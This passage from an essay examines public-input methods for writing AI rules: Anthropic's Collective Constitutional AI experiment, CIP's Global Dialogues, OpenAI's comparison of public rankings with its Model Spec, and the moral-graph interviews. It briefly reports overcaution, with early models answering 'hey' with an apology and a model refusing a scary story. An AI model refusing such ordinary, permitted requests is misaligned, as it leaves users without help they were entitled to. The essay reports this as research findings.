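People in poorer countries may be less able to resist AI, or even to use much less of it, as religious critics in rich countries sometimes recommend. Well over a million Filipinos work in call centres and other outsourced office jobs, which AI is changing quickly, and a worker who refuses to use it may lose her job to someone who uses it. A student whose parents can't afford a tutor gives up more by avoiding chatbots than a student who has a tutor. Even the Amish can refuse technologies partly because they have farms, businesses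 and neighbours to support them.

The argument is a good reason not to tell poor people to abstain, but a less persuasive reason to think that AI is good for them. Leo XIII's point about wages applies here, since the lack of a better option may be the only reason a call-centre worker agrees to train the system that will replace her. A church that took her situation seriously would have to help provide a better option, for instance by supporting her union or running a free tutoring scheme, before asking her to refuse anything.

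The Standard's article says that many young people in Africa already ask AI the questions they once took to parents, pastors and imams, and that someone who asks in Swahili may get a less accurate answer without realising it. If religious leaders refused to deal with AI companies, those young people would probably keep asking, and the answers would be no better.

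## Anthropic's publicly written constitution for a language model

Outsiders cannot tell what religious leaders changed in the constitution for Anthropic's Claude models, but an earlier experiment is much better documented. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that works on public input into AI, asked about a thousand Americans to write rules for a chatbot. The two organizations trained a language model on those rules and published the votes, the code and many of their doubts.

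The experiment relied on Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic had already developed. Developers write principles in ordinary language and train a model to follow them. At the time, Claude's constitution had 58 principles that Anthropic's employees had chosen, drawing partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* explains that the experiment started from this method because people who know nothing about machine learning can still read a written rule and object to it.

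### From 1,127 statements to 275

Participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 1,002 participants roughly matched US adults in age, gender, income and geography. The researchers could not match them by race because the recruitment company's tools did not allow it.

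To qualify, people had to say they had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In pilots without this filter, many statements were confused or off topic. The researchers assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But far more people have heard of a product than have both read and talked about it, so the sample probably left out most people with little interest in AI, quite possibly including the eighty-year-old woman.

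The researchers wrote 21 "seed" statements to show participants what a usable rule looked like, and based seven of them on Anthropic's constitution. Participants then submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (Huang and colleagues give an average of 34 per person, which is what one gets by dividing the votes by the number of statements instead.)

CIP's staff removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant or technically impossible, which left 275. A typical participant voted on at most about one in seven of them. Some of the rejected statements expressed moral opinions. For example, the moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution can't give a chatbot the means to report anyone. People may still disagree about whether an AI system should inform on its users, and the answer matters once a system is able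 to.

### How the researchers scored agreement

The researchers chose the rules using Polis's measure of group-aware consensus. They worried that if they simply took the statements with the most support, a large group could outvote a small one on everything.

The software first placed participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who had voted alike close together, and then looked for clusters. It found two opinion groups. For each statement *s*, the researchers estimated the probability that a random member of each group *g* would vote "agree", and multiplied the results:

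GAC(*s*) = ∏ P(agree | *g*, *s*), taken over all groups *g*.

Suppose one group contains 80% of the voters and the other 20%.

| | Agreement in the larger group | Agreement in the smaller group | Agreement overall | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 90% | 50% | 82% | 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45 |
| Statement 2 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 |

Statement 1 has more supporters, but Statement 2 gets the higher score because the smaller group supports it as strongly as the larger one does.

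Neither statement would have qualified. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723, which two groups reach if about 85% of each agree (0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.723). Even if everybody in one group agreed, at least 72.3% of the other had to agree. In the example, fewer than 6% of all voters could keep a statement out if they all belonged to the smaller group. A "pass" also counted against a statement, so unsure voters had the same effect as those who objected.

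The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 as well. This put the cutoff at 85% agreement, though nobody had decided that was the right level for a rule. They matched Anthropic's constitution because they knew the training method worked with one of that length and density, and they didn't want to risk a very different one. The median statement scored 0.70, so they accepted fewer than half of the 275.

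The cut-off excluded contested claims about the good almost by design. Anthropic's own account of the experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI*, gives two conflicting statements that failed for lack of consensus. One asked the AI to put the common good before individual preferences or rights, and the other asked it to put individual liberty before collective welfare. The researchers had written both as seeds. They had marked eight of their seeds as potentially controversial, including ones about free speech, marginalised communities and democracy. Of those eight, only the one about conspiracy theories has a close counterpart in the final constitution.

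There is a good case for a high cut-off when a single model has to serve everyone, since people on the losing side can't easily avoid using it. But users will still raise questions that the constitution leaves out. If someone asks the chatbot whether to take a job abroad or stay near an ailing father, the slant of its answer will come from the rest of its training.

The formula also protects only minorities that form a cluster. If the Amish made up 2% of the voters and were spread across both groups, they could all reject a statement and barely affect its score. If the software had found a third group, 85% agreement in every group would have given a score of only 0.61, so statements would have needed much broader agreement to pass the same cut-off.

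### Turning statements into training

The researchers next merged similar statements, which left 75 principles. Anthropic says they debated this step, because keeping the duplicates might have better reflected what most people cared about. They also gave every principle equal weight, though participants presumably considered some more important than others.

They then reworded the principles as instructions for comparing two responses. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This was a small change for most statements, but it weakened the absolute ones. Participants had written that the AI should *never* control humans, but the model learned from an instruction to choose the response *least likely* to do so.

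In training, a language model acting as a grader compared two answers to the same prompt and picked the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model, which rewarded the chatbot for the kind of answer the grader picked. They called this chatbot the Public model, and trained a second one, the Standard model, in the same way on Anthropic's own principles.

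Technical decisions affected how much the public's rules could influence a model. The researchers used the same prompts for both models, which Anthropic calls "likely a mistake", because some of the public's principles had little to do with any of the prompts. A rule about accessibility, for example, has little effect if hardly any training conversations involve disabled people. Early versions of both models were also so cautious that they answered "hey" with an apology. The researchers fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight, which changed the balance between caution and usefulness without a vote by the participants.

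### What the public asked for

By the researchers' count, the two constitutions share about half their concepts. Some of this overlap comes from the seed statements. Nine of the 21 seeds appear in the public constitution, some merged with participants' statements, and five of those nine came from Anthropic's list. Participants voted for them, so they belong there, but agreeing with Anthropic's idea is weaker evidence than thinking of it independently.

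The public principles put more emphasis than Anthropic's on objectivity and on showing all sides of a question. They also include a rule about being accessible to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's list lacks. More than half of them encourage good behavior, while most of Anthropic's discourage bad behavior.

Anthropic's list had four principles against offending people from non-Western or poorer cultures, but the public list has none. A seed statement about respecting non-Western perspectives was also left off. Since every voter lived in the United States, people from those cultures abroad could not vote for the protection. A company that replaced its own rules with those chosen by one country's public could easily lose the rules that protect people elsewhere.

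Several public principles are vague or odd, which is unsurprising given that a thousand people wrote them one sentence at a time. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists instructions to choose the response that is "most worthwhile", "more convenient" or "least scary", or that has "the least jealousy towards humans".

### What changed in the model

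Huang and colleagues compared the Public and Standard models with each other and with Claude Instant 1.2, a commercial model of the same size.

| Test | Public model | Standard model | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |
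| "Harmfulness", Elo score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

The two models were equally capable for practical purposes. Elo is a rating system borrowed from chess, and the scores here come from people who chatted with two models at once and chose the reply they preferred. The last row is labelled "Harmfulness" in the paper's table, as above, but the text describes the same figures as harmlessness and then concludes that people found the Standard model slightly more *helpful*, so it is unclear whether that model did slightly better or slightly worse. The difference is small either way, since 22 points on the usual Elo scale means winning about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the gap only just statistically significant, while Anthropic reports no significant difference.

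The clearest result was that the Public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, including age, race, religion and disability. The test, called BBQ, checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. The drop in bias was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's interest in accessibility. But Anthropic calls the overall difference small, and with only one model per constitution, it is hard to tell how much came from the content of the rules.

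The Public model's answers to survey questions were two to three percentage points less similar than the other model's to those of Americans across the political spectrum. Both models were closer to liberals than to conservatives. The researchers think the Public model scored lower because it more often declined to give an opinion. If so, it may have been doing what participants asked, since people who want an impartial chatbot don't necessarily want it to share their politics.

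The researchers also wrote prompts to bring out differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the Standard model said it had no view. When asked for a very scary story about death, the Standard model told one, while the Public model refused, apparently because of the rule against scary responses. The participants who agreed to that rule probably did not mean to ban scary stories. They might have worded it differently if they had seen examples of the answers it would produce. Huang and colleagues suggest providing such examples in future.

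Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests measured whether the Public model followed its constitution. Anthropic later used one idea from the experiment, adding a principle about disability rights to Claude's constitution when it released Claude 3 in 2024. In 2026 it published a very different constitution of its own.

### Voting without giving reasons

The participants did not deliberate in the sense used here, although Anthropic describes the experiment as an "online deliberation process". They read instructions and a page of frequently asked questions, then voted on a series of statements. Nobody had to give a reason or respond to someone else's. A participant who thought a statement was mistaken could write a rival statement, but the person who wrote the original might never see it. Huang and colleagues list deliberation between participants as a way to improve the method.

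The process was still better than an ordinary opinion poll in one respect, because the participants wrote most of the statements. On Polis, a participant who disliked a statement's wording could propose another, subject to moderation, whereas the British jurors who objected to the word "any" had to persuade the organisers to change how the jury voted.

Huang and colleagues infer from low polarisation that public participation might transcend partisan divides. Their polarisation index is one minus the gap between the share of people who agree with a statement and the share who disagree. The median was 0.25, which is the score when, for example, 85% agree, 10% disagree and 5% pass (1 − (0.85 − 0.10) = 0.25). But hardly anyone would vote against respect or honesty, so this result depends on how general the statements were. Participants might have disagreed much more about what respect requires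 when, say, a teenager asks a chatbot to help hide a relationship from her parents.

### Whether anyone asked about a good life

The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants were asked how a product should behave, but never directly what makes a human life go well. A few of their principles still relate to that question, favouring responses that contribute to "the good of humans", promote good mental health, help communities flourish together and respect human autonomy.

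These phrases do not settle the disagreement about flourishing. A hedonist and a perfectionist can both vote for "the good of humans" because each can define it in his own way. Suppose the eighty-year-old woman tells a chatbot that she is lonely and would like to talk all evening. A grader could decide that either keeping her company or encouraging her to ring her sister is better for her mental health. The principle about autonomy favours letting her choose, while the one about communities favours encouraging her to ring her sister. The researchers did not ask participants how to trade off such principles, and left those decisions to the model.

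Anthropic's own list was more definite on this point. It included an instruction to choose the response "least intended to build a relationship with the user", which would rule out most AI companions. The public constitution has no such rule. It favours the friendliest response, and also the one that makes clearest that it comes from an AI and "least leads a person on". Together, these might permit an honest companion. But this should not be read as the public's considered view of companionship, because nobody asked them about it.

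So the participants decided some rules for an experimental model, but did little to find out whether any claim about flourishing was true. They had no chance to test such a claim against an objection or someone else's experience, and the cut-off would have removed any claim that divided them.

### Community Models

The Collective Intelligence Project has since tried the method with smaller groups. Its *Community Models* (2025) describes a free tool that lets any community write a constitution on Polis and select principles by group-aware consensus. The tool requires no model training. When a user asks a question, the model compares it with the constitution, drafts an answer, checks the draft against the principles and revises it.

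One of the first groups to use it was the Second Life Project, for people returning to society after long prison sentences. Members knew that therapists employed by parole departments can pass on what they hear to parole agents, so the usual advice to talk to a therapist could get someone into trouble. In their constitution, they instructed the model to recommend a lawyer before a parole officer. Like the embryo jurors, they knew from experience something that outside experts would probably have missed. Journalists in Sri Lanka and online influencers in Nigeria also wrote constitutions.

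All three groups finished their constitutions, but many members hardly used the resulting chatbots. CIP says this is because a person who wants a different kind of answer can ask an ordinary chatbot. It now thinks collective rules are more useful where individuals can't control the system, for example when a school district introduces AI tutors. The council buying companions for isolated residents would be a similar case. CIP also found that people easily agreed on values such as fairness but struggled to say what those values required of a model, so it recommends starting from specific answers that models get wrong. OpenAI has also asked people to judge actual answers, and compared their judgments with its Model Spec.

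The Collective Intelligence Project's (CIP) Weval system turns public input into tests of AI models. CIP's *Democracy and AI* (2025) describes a process in which about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives in the United States produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging political bias, with over 70% consensus across the groups. In October 2026, CIP published lessons from a similar evaluation on free expression, with input from 2,200 people in the United States, Britain and India. Free speech was among the subjects excluded by the cut-off in 2023. A test can accommodate some disagreement because it can report how a model does by different people's standards, whereas a single model has to behave in some particular way.

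### The Global Dialogues

CIP also runs the Global Dialogues, online consultations that it launched in February 2025 and repeats roughly every two months. Participants answer questions about AI and vote on one another's answers.

Some of the questions are much more directly about flourishing than those in the 2023 experiment. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* (2026), which covers seven rounds, reports that 54% of people found AI companions acceptable for lonely people. One in five said they would rely on emotional support from AI even knowing that it wasn't "genuine", a choice somewhat similar to plugging into Nozick's experience machine for part of the day. People were stricter about children, and 73% favoured actively discouraging them from becoming attached to AI. If Americans in 2023 had been as divided about companions for lonely adults, a rule for or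 against them would have fallen far short of the cut-off.

Some of CIP's published figures conflict. In its review of 2025, CIP reports six dialogues with over 10,000 participants, but in its index, published less than a month later, it reports seven with more than 6,000. The lower figure is more plausible because recent rounds have had just over 1,000 people each. CIP also reports in the review that 58% of people agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local elected representatives. In the index, 58% trust chatbots more than elected representatives, and only 37% thought AI would make better decisions. CIP may have confused the two figures or used different rounds. It asked a similar question about governments in a later round and got 38%, which supports the 37% figure.

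That later round, the eighth, came closest to asking what a good life contains. Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* (2026) reports that 1,041 people in 64 countries imagined a future in which AI does most tasks. When asked to choose, 52% preferred a society that guarantees jobs and 39% preferred one that guarantees an income. Many who chose jobs said that work gives people purpose and social connection. Those who chose income often valued purpose too, but thought people could find it more easily if they didn't have to work to survive. A perfectionist could accept either argument, since both treat worthwhile activity as part of a good life and differ on which society would produce more of it.

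The wording somewhat favoured jobs, because the guaranteed jobs came with shorter hours and better conditions. Only 27% of participants said their current job was good by their own definition, so some may have been voting for better jobs more than for work itself.

People disagreed more about their reasons than about the choice itself. Only 10% of Buddhist participants agreed that a guaranteed income would breed laziness and decadence, compared with 75% of participants in Indonesia. There were only about a thousand participants in total, so the Buddhist group must be fairly small, and its exact figure could easily be off. But a gap that wide suggests that people with quite different conceptions of the good can support the same policy, as Maritain found with human rights.

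CIP sometimes describes its participants as a representative sample of the globe. It is more cautious in its report on the eighth round, where it says that participants were recruited through the website Prolific, that 67% were under 35, and that they were mostly urban and digitally engaged. Such a group can say little about what very old people want from AI companions, and its answers are not a sound basis for claims about humanity's view of work.

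CIP says that Meta, the AI company Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes have used the dialogues to test their assumptions and plan evaluations. It lists Anthropic and OpenAI as partners. These ties may give participants more influence than an independent survey would, but the review does not identify any specific change that a company made to a model because of what they said.

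## OpenAI's comparison of public judgement with its Model Spec

OpenAI began paying for experiments in public input at about the same time as Anthropic. In May 2023 it offered ten grants of $100,000 each for ideas about how a democratic process could set rules for AI systems. One grant funded work on the moral graph, a map of which values people consider wiser than others. OpenAI set up its own public input team in January 2024, and later ran pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the early findings led directly to some changes in the Model Spec. In August 2025 the company published a fuller study comparing people's judgements of specific answers with the Model Spec.

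### Ranking four answers

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes about 1,000 participants who lived in 19 countries and were originally from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States. They could write their comments in their own language but had to be able to read English, a requirement that excludes most of the world's population.

OpenAI showed participants prompts on which people might reasonably disagree about the best answer, rather than asking them to read the Model Spec, which is very long. One prompt asked for a steamy novella about honeymooners in Santorini and allowed explicit language, according to Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment*, which keeps a partial copy of the study. For each prompt, the researchers generated three answers meant to reflect different realistic opinions about how to reply, and added a fourth from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released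 in 2024.

For each of five to twenty prompts, every participant ranked the four answers, explained the ranking, scored ready-made criteria for judging the answers, and wrote some criteria of their own. The study therefore produced at least about 5,000 rankings.

The researchers then gave a reasoning model the Model Spec and asked it to rank the same four answers by how well they followed the document. They call this model the Model Spec Ranker. Where its ranking differed from the participants', the researchers looked for anything in the Model Spec that OpenAI might need to change.

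### What 80% agreement measures

When GPT-5 Thinking ranked the answers, participants agreed with it about 80% of the time on average. OpenAI's account does not give the formula, but it refers to "pairwise preferences", which suggests that the researchers counted pairs of answers. Suppose a participant ranks four answers A, B, C, D and the model ranks them B, A, C, D. They agree on five of the six pairs, or 83%, but disagree about which answer is best, and a user normally sees only one answer.

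If OpenAI did count pairs, a ranker that ordered the answers at random would agree with people half the time. An average of 80% is therefore three-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement:

(0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

It is harder to tell how much of this agreement comes from the Model Spec. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, and it acknowledges that this probably influenced how the model read the rules. A model that has learned what people like could match their rankings fairly well without any rules. If the same model agreed with participants 75% of the time without the Model Spec, for example, the document would account for only five of the 80 percentage points. OpenAI could test this by running the ranking model without the document, or with a rival company's constitution in its place, but it does not report doing so.

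Knowing how often participants agreed with one another would also help. A score of 80% would be impressive for a single set of rules if two people typically agreed on 70% of pairs, but poor if they agreed on 95%.

The Model Spec is also open to interpretation. OpenAI gives the example of an instruction that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the spectrum of opinion. Two careful readers, or two ranking models, could apply that instruction differently to the same four answers. The 80% figure is best understood as agreement between participants and one model's reading of the rules. It doesn't show that participants would have endorsed the rules if they had read them.

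It also doesn't show that they agreed about why an answer was good, since a hedonist and a perfectionist could rank the same answer first for different reasons. The participants' written explanations could reveal such differences, so they are more useful than the rankings for the question of flourishing. OpenAI has published the data on the website Hugging Face, so other researchers can look for these differences.

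Agreement was high on honesty about uncertainty, not overstepping, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around whether a model should be willing to write political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. To sort the results by subject, the researchers had GPT-5 Thinking grade how relevant each conversation was to each part of the Model Spec, and kept those with the top grade. Much of the measurement therefore relied on the same model that did the ranking.

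### From a disagreement to a proposed rule

OpenAI tried two ways of using disagreements to reword the Model Spec. In the automated one, a reasoning model analysed the rankings and explanations where participants and the ranker differed, then suggested changes. The ranker ranked the answers again under each suggestion, and the system kept the changes that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. One version of this process read large batches of conversations, which should make broad patterns easier to spot, while another read one conversation at a time to consider subtler problems. The two versions produced many of the same proposals.

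In the other method, a researcher read the responses as a whole and proposed changes. A reasoning model then judged whether participants' explanations supported each proposal, contradicted it or were unrelated to it. For one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this preference.

The automated method is cheaper to extend to many more people, which matters because testing proposals requires hundreds of thousands of rankings. But it only checks whether new wording makes the ranker rank responses more like the participants did. Wording could pass that test because of a quirk of one model, and OpenAI accepts that a different model might produce different proposals. It also accepts that people may not see the process as legitimate, because so many automated steps make it hard to follow.

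The researcher's method has a different weakness, which is that someone has to read thousands of comments and decide which of them point to a general rule. British statisticians made a similar judgement when they drew domains of well-being from postcards. OpenAI concedes that it could only be certain it had judged correctly by going back to people and asking them about the proposed rule and its effects.

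Staff then reviewed proposals from either method internally, weighing them against existing safety policy, product changes already under way and risks that the data could not reveal. Meanwhile, the research team kept revising the wording. OpenAI distinguishes clarifications, which fit the existing principles, from changes of principle. The more authority a rule has, the less willing OpenAI is to accept a change to it.

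### Which changes OpenAI made

OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a summary by an AI vendor, lists one change that OpenAI adopted and two that it didn't. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists the same three, but both probably drew on the same OpenAI page. The text of the Model Spec before and after the study is better evidence of what changed. The table compares the April version (OpenAI, 2025) with the October version (OpenAI, 2025).

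| Subject | April 2025 | October 2025 | Connection with the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political persuasion for a general audience | OpenAI allowed "general persuasive political content" | OpenAI allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the political topic | OpenAI adopted this change from the study |
| Political persuasion tailored to a person or group | OpenAI prohibited it | OpenAI still prohibits it | Many participants wanted more of it; OpenAI refused because of the risk of political targeting on a large scale |
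| Erotica for adults | OpenAI prohibited it in most contexts but was exploring a "grown-up mode" | OpenAI kept the prohibition and the plan to explore | Many participants supported it; OpenAI postponed it for more research and product work |
| Criticism of pseudoscience | No example | In a new example, a model that refuses to criticise conversion therapy has made a mistake | It fits a disagreement in the study, but OpenAI may have added it for other reasons |
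| Indirect signs of suicidal intent | No mention | The model should respond supportively even if the user does not state the intent | It closely matches what the researcher inferred, so the study probably contributed |

The change on political content was small, since the April Model Spec already included a persuasive speech for "Candidate X" as an example of a good response. The new wording mainly clarifies that the limit depends on the audience, not the topic. Participants may have ranked answers differently from the ranker because the old text was vague, rather than because they disagreed with OpenAI about the principle.

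The new passage on suicide makes more practical difference. In OpenAI's example, a user who has lost a job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy rope. A model that names a hardware shop now breaks a rule. But the change doesn't settle any dispute about what makes a life go well, because hedonists, desire theorists and others would all want the model to notice that the user may be in danger. If participants prompted the change, they helped OpenAI recognise this kind of situation without having to choose between conceptions of the good.

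Conversion therapy, which tries to change people's sexual orientation or gender identity, is more contested. In OpenAI's example, the model cites the therapy's links with depression and anxiety and its lack of scientific support, and adds that it is criticising the practice, not any religion. Many believers could accept these reasons, but they would not satisfy someone who thinks that living by a religious teaching about sex matters more than feeling better.

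OpenAI also changed how much authority its own rules have. In April the table's rules about politics and erotica were both at the "platform" level. By October OpenAI had put the rule against tailored persuasion at the "root" level, where nobody can override it in a conversation, and the rule against erotica at the "system" level, where OpenAI can vary it by product or by users' age. This fits its reasons for the two decisions, because it regards tailored persuasion as dangerous and erotica as something it hasn't yet worked out how to offer safely. Participants had asked for both, but the change made only erotica easier to allow later.

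### Judging one answer at a time

OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged each answer in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. The refusal to allow tailored persuasion illustrates this limit of the method.

In one of the Model Spec's examples, a 41-year-old father of two who is thinking of voting for Candidate X asks the model to change his mind. The model may give him information about his interests and general arguments for the other candidate, but not arguments tailored to him. A participant who saw only this conversation could reasonably think the model was being unhelpful, since the man asked to be challenged. OpenAI made this rule because anybody could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate. For example, a campaign could describe a million voters and get an argument tailored to each.

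That is a good reason, but ordinary people can understand it. The British embryo jurors dealt with harder questions about what a permission might lead to, and wrote conditions to limit it. OpenAI didn't explain the risk to its participants and ask again, so it can't tell whether they wanted tailored arguments because they disagreed with its judgement or because they had less information. The same applies to erotica, which participants judged without having to consider children's safety or whether adults might become emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

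The participants also didn't deliberate together. Unlike Anthropic's voters in 2023, they had to give reasons, but nobody replied to them. One advantage is that a thousand people who have never met can't pressure one another, whereas some British jurors may have moved towards the majority as the days went on. If people in Kenya, Chile and Japan separately gave the same reason for preferring an answer, OpenAI should take that reason seriously. But if someone overlooked an important fact or relied on a prejudice, no other participant could point it out.

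Finally, participants never saw the proposed rules. A person may prefer an answer because it is shorter or kinder, and a researcher or model may wrongly infer that the person holds some principle about free speech. OpenAI had shown people proposed rules in its earlier pilots, so it knew how to ask about them. A second session with even a hundred of the original participants could have caught some of these mistakes before the internal review.

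These limits matter much more if the rankings are supposed to show what is good for people than if OpenAI only wants default behaviour that most users find acceptable. First impressions of answers are useful for choosing acceptable defaults, but they are weak evidence of how an answer affects somebody's life.

OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left most of their disagreements for later research. Anthropic's cut-off had a similar effect. OpenAI says that disagreements reveal cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone, and it suggests offering several defaults reflecting different value systems. This might suit both a grieving believer and a grieving atheist, but somebody would have to write each default and decide which one people see first.

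### The case for starting this way

OpenAI presents the study as an early test of the whole process, from collecting opinions to editing the Model Spec. A smaller, more deliberative exercise might have produced better rules without teaching the company how to collect opinions from a much larger public.

Specific answers are also easier to judge than general principles, as the Collective Intelligence Project learned from its community constitutions. A person who has never thought about "objectivity" can still explain why a reply about an election seems slanted. Because OpenAI compared these judgements with a published document, outsiders can see what OpenAI changed and what it kept. They can't do that when a company collects feedback and adjusts its models privately.

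The company also argues that it can't leave such decisions to the models. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says that intelligence alone doesn't tell a model what trade-offs to make about values, and that written rules give people something to debate. It also says that OpenAI is still investing in collective alignment. But OpenAI's staff keep control of the Model Spec. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and people from several departments approve the final version. The study let the public influence them but not overrule them, and who should have the final say is a separate question.

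### Rules that depend on a view of the good life

OpenAI says it doesn't want its models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society. That would make OpenAI the judge of morality for a very large number of people. The Model Spec mostly lets users decide what they want, which is close to a desire theory of well-being, though the company's stated reasons are autonomy and intellectual freedom.

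The October version nevertheless contains a root-level rule, "Respect real-world ties", that no user can switch off. It forbids any relationship with the user that undermines "the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". In one example, a user asks whether it is all right to have romantic feelings for the model. The model answers warmly that it is, provided the feelings don't make the user withdraw from "what really matters in life".

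This rule would affect the eighty-year-old woman more than anything OpenAI adopted about political speeches. Her companion could be friendly and keep her company, but it could not encourage her to give up on her neighbour, even if she asked it to. An objective list theorist would probably approve, while a desire theorist would want to know whether she had thought carefully about the choice. The rule protects her desire for human company as well as her ability to find it, so it does more than prevent harm that she would recognise herself.

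The rule may well be right, but OpenAI's account of the study doesn't connect it with the participants. The company's next large addition on users' well-being, described in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (December 2025), was a set of principles for users aged 13 to 17, based on expert guidance and developmental science. Experts can say how chatbots are likely to affect teenagers' sleep or friendships, but their expertise gives them less authority on how much an adult should value human company over a conversation she enjoys with a chatbot.

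OpenAI already has a method for asking people about that. It could show the question about romantic feelings to several hundred people, including some who are old and live alone, with four answers that reflect different views of companionship. It could then ask them to discuss their reasons with each other, and OpenAI could show them the rule before adopting it.

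## Using language models to draw out values and find common ground

Anthropic's voters and OpenAI's participants each worked alone. Giving all of them a real conversation would have taken many interviewers and mediators, but language models could do some of that work cheaply. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, has used a chatbot to interview people about their values. Google DeepMind has built a system that drafts statements for a divided group to endorse.

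### Interviews about what matters

The institute's project is the moral graph, which OpenAI helped fund. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) starts from the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that a value is a criterion for making choices that is not merely instrumental. Suppose a man wants a restaurant where he can catch up with an old friend. That the restaurant be open is only a practical requirement. If he also wants a place suited to intimate conversation, he is using a criterion he cares about for its own sake.

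The researchers therefore record a value as a short list of things a person pays attention to when choosing, and keep only those the person regards as part of living well. This method addresses flourishing more directly than a vote on whether a chatbot should be "fun".

Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In the second, a parent asks how to deal with a ten-year-old who sits at his computer and won't do his homework. In the third, someone asks what weapons the rioters at the US Capitol used on 6 January 2021.

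GPT-4, an OpenAI model, then interviewed the participant about what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. If people replied with a slogan or a rule, it asked what good thing the rule protects. If they got stuck, it asked for a story from their own lives or about someone they admired. It then wrote a card with a title, a summary and the list of considerations, and the participant could ask for changes. The interview produced a card for 97% of participants.

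### How votes become a ranking

The researchers next wanted to know which values were wiser. They defined one value as wiser than another in a given situation if someone who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second there. The wiser value might clarify what was really important about the other, or balance it with something else that matters.

Because people find this hard to judge in the abstract, GPT-4 wrote short stories about characters who move from one value to another. In one, someone who wanted to instil discipline realises that the underlying aim was a sense of achievement, and that curiosity can be a better way to reach it. Each participant read three stories and said whether the character had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second.

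Here is an invented example, in which twelve people read each story about how a chatbot should treat a lonely woman.

| The character moves from | to | Readers who say "wiser" | Arrow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheering her up | Listening to her | 8 of 12 | Yes |
| Distracting her | Listening to her | 9 of 12 | Yes |
| Listening to her | Helping her feel needed | 7 of 12 | Yes |
| Distracting her | Cheering her up | 4 of 12 | No |

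These votes produce a small graph:

```
Cheering her up ──┐
                  ├──> Listening to her ──> Helping her feel needed
Distracting her ──┘
```

The researchers rank the values with PageRank, a method that Google's founders devised for web pages. Every value gets the same base score and passes on a share of its total, usually 85%, along its arrows. In this graph a base of 0.125 makes the four scores add up to 1. Cheering her up and distracting her have no arrows pointing to them, so they stay at 0.125. The others score

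Listening to her = 0.125 + 0.85 × (0.125 + 0.125) ≈ 0.338

Helping her feel needed = 0.125 + 0.85 × 0.338 ≈ 0.412.

Helping her feel needed ranks first, even though only one arrow points to it and two point to listening, because it improves on a value that already ranks highly. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by following a chain of referrals instead of holding an election. A ranking made this way can also change easily. If one of the seven people who approved the third story had said no, its arrow would have disappeared and listening would have ranked first.

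The real arrows were also based on few votes. The 500 participants read three stories each, which gave about 1,500 judgements for a graph of 100 arrows. That is at most 15 judgements per arrow on average, and fewer after excluding judgements of stories that most readers rejected.

### What the 500 participants produced

The participants roughly matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation, and typically finished in about 15 minutes. Their interviews produced 85 values after GPT-4 merged duplicates. Most participants (89.1%) felt the process represented them well, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the others. The researchers also ran two Polis votes with 300 people each, one of which repeated Anthropic's experiment, and participants rated the moral graph higher on every question about legitimacy.

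Klingefjord and colleagues hoped the method would bring out expertise without anyone deciding beforehand who the experts were. To check, they found 60 interviews in which a participant said she had had an abortion or considered one. The most common value in those interviews was "Informed Autonomy", which rose towards the top of the ranking as more people took part but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. This is encouraging but thin evidence, since only about 13 of the 60 interviews (22%) produced that value. The other women arrived at 19 different values, and some of these women may have disagreed with "Informed Autonomy".

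The most striking result is harder to interpret because the researchers describe it in two ways. According to the main text, participants saw their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% agreed that their value's position was fair. According to an appendix, 89% of people with a "less wise" value endorsed the winning value over their own. The appendix's version would be much better evidence of insight, since people can think a contest was fair without agreeing that their value deserved to lose.

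### The Habermas Machine

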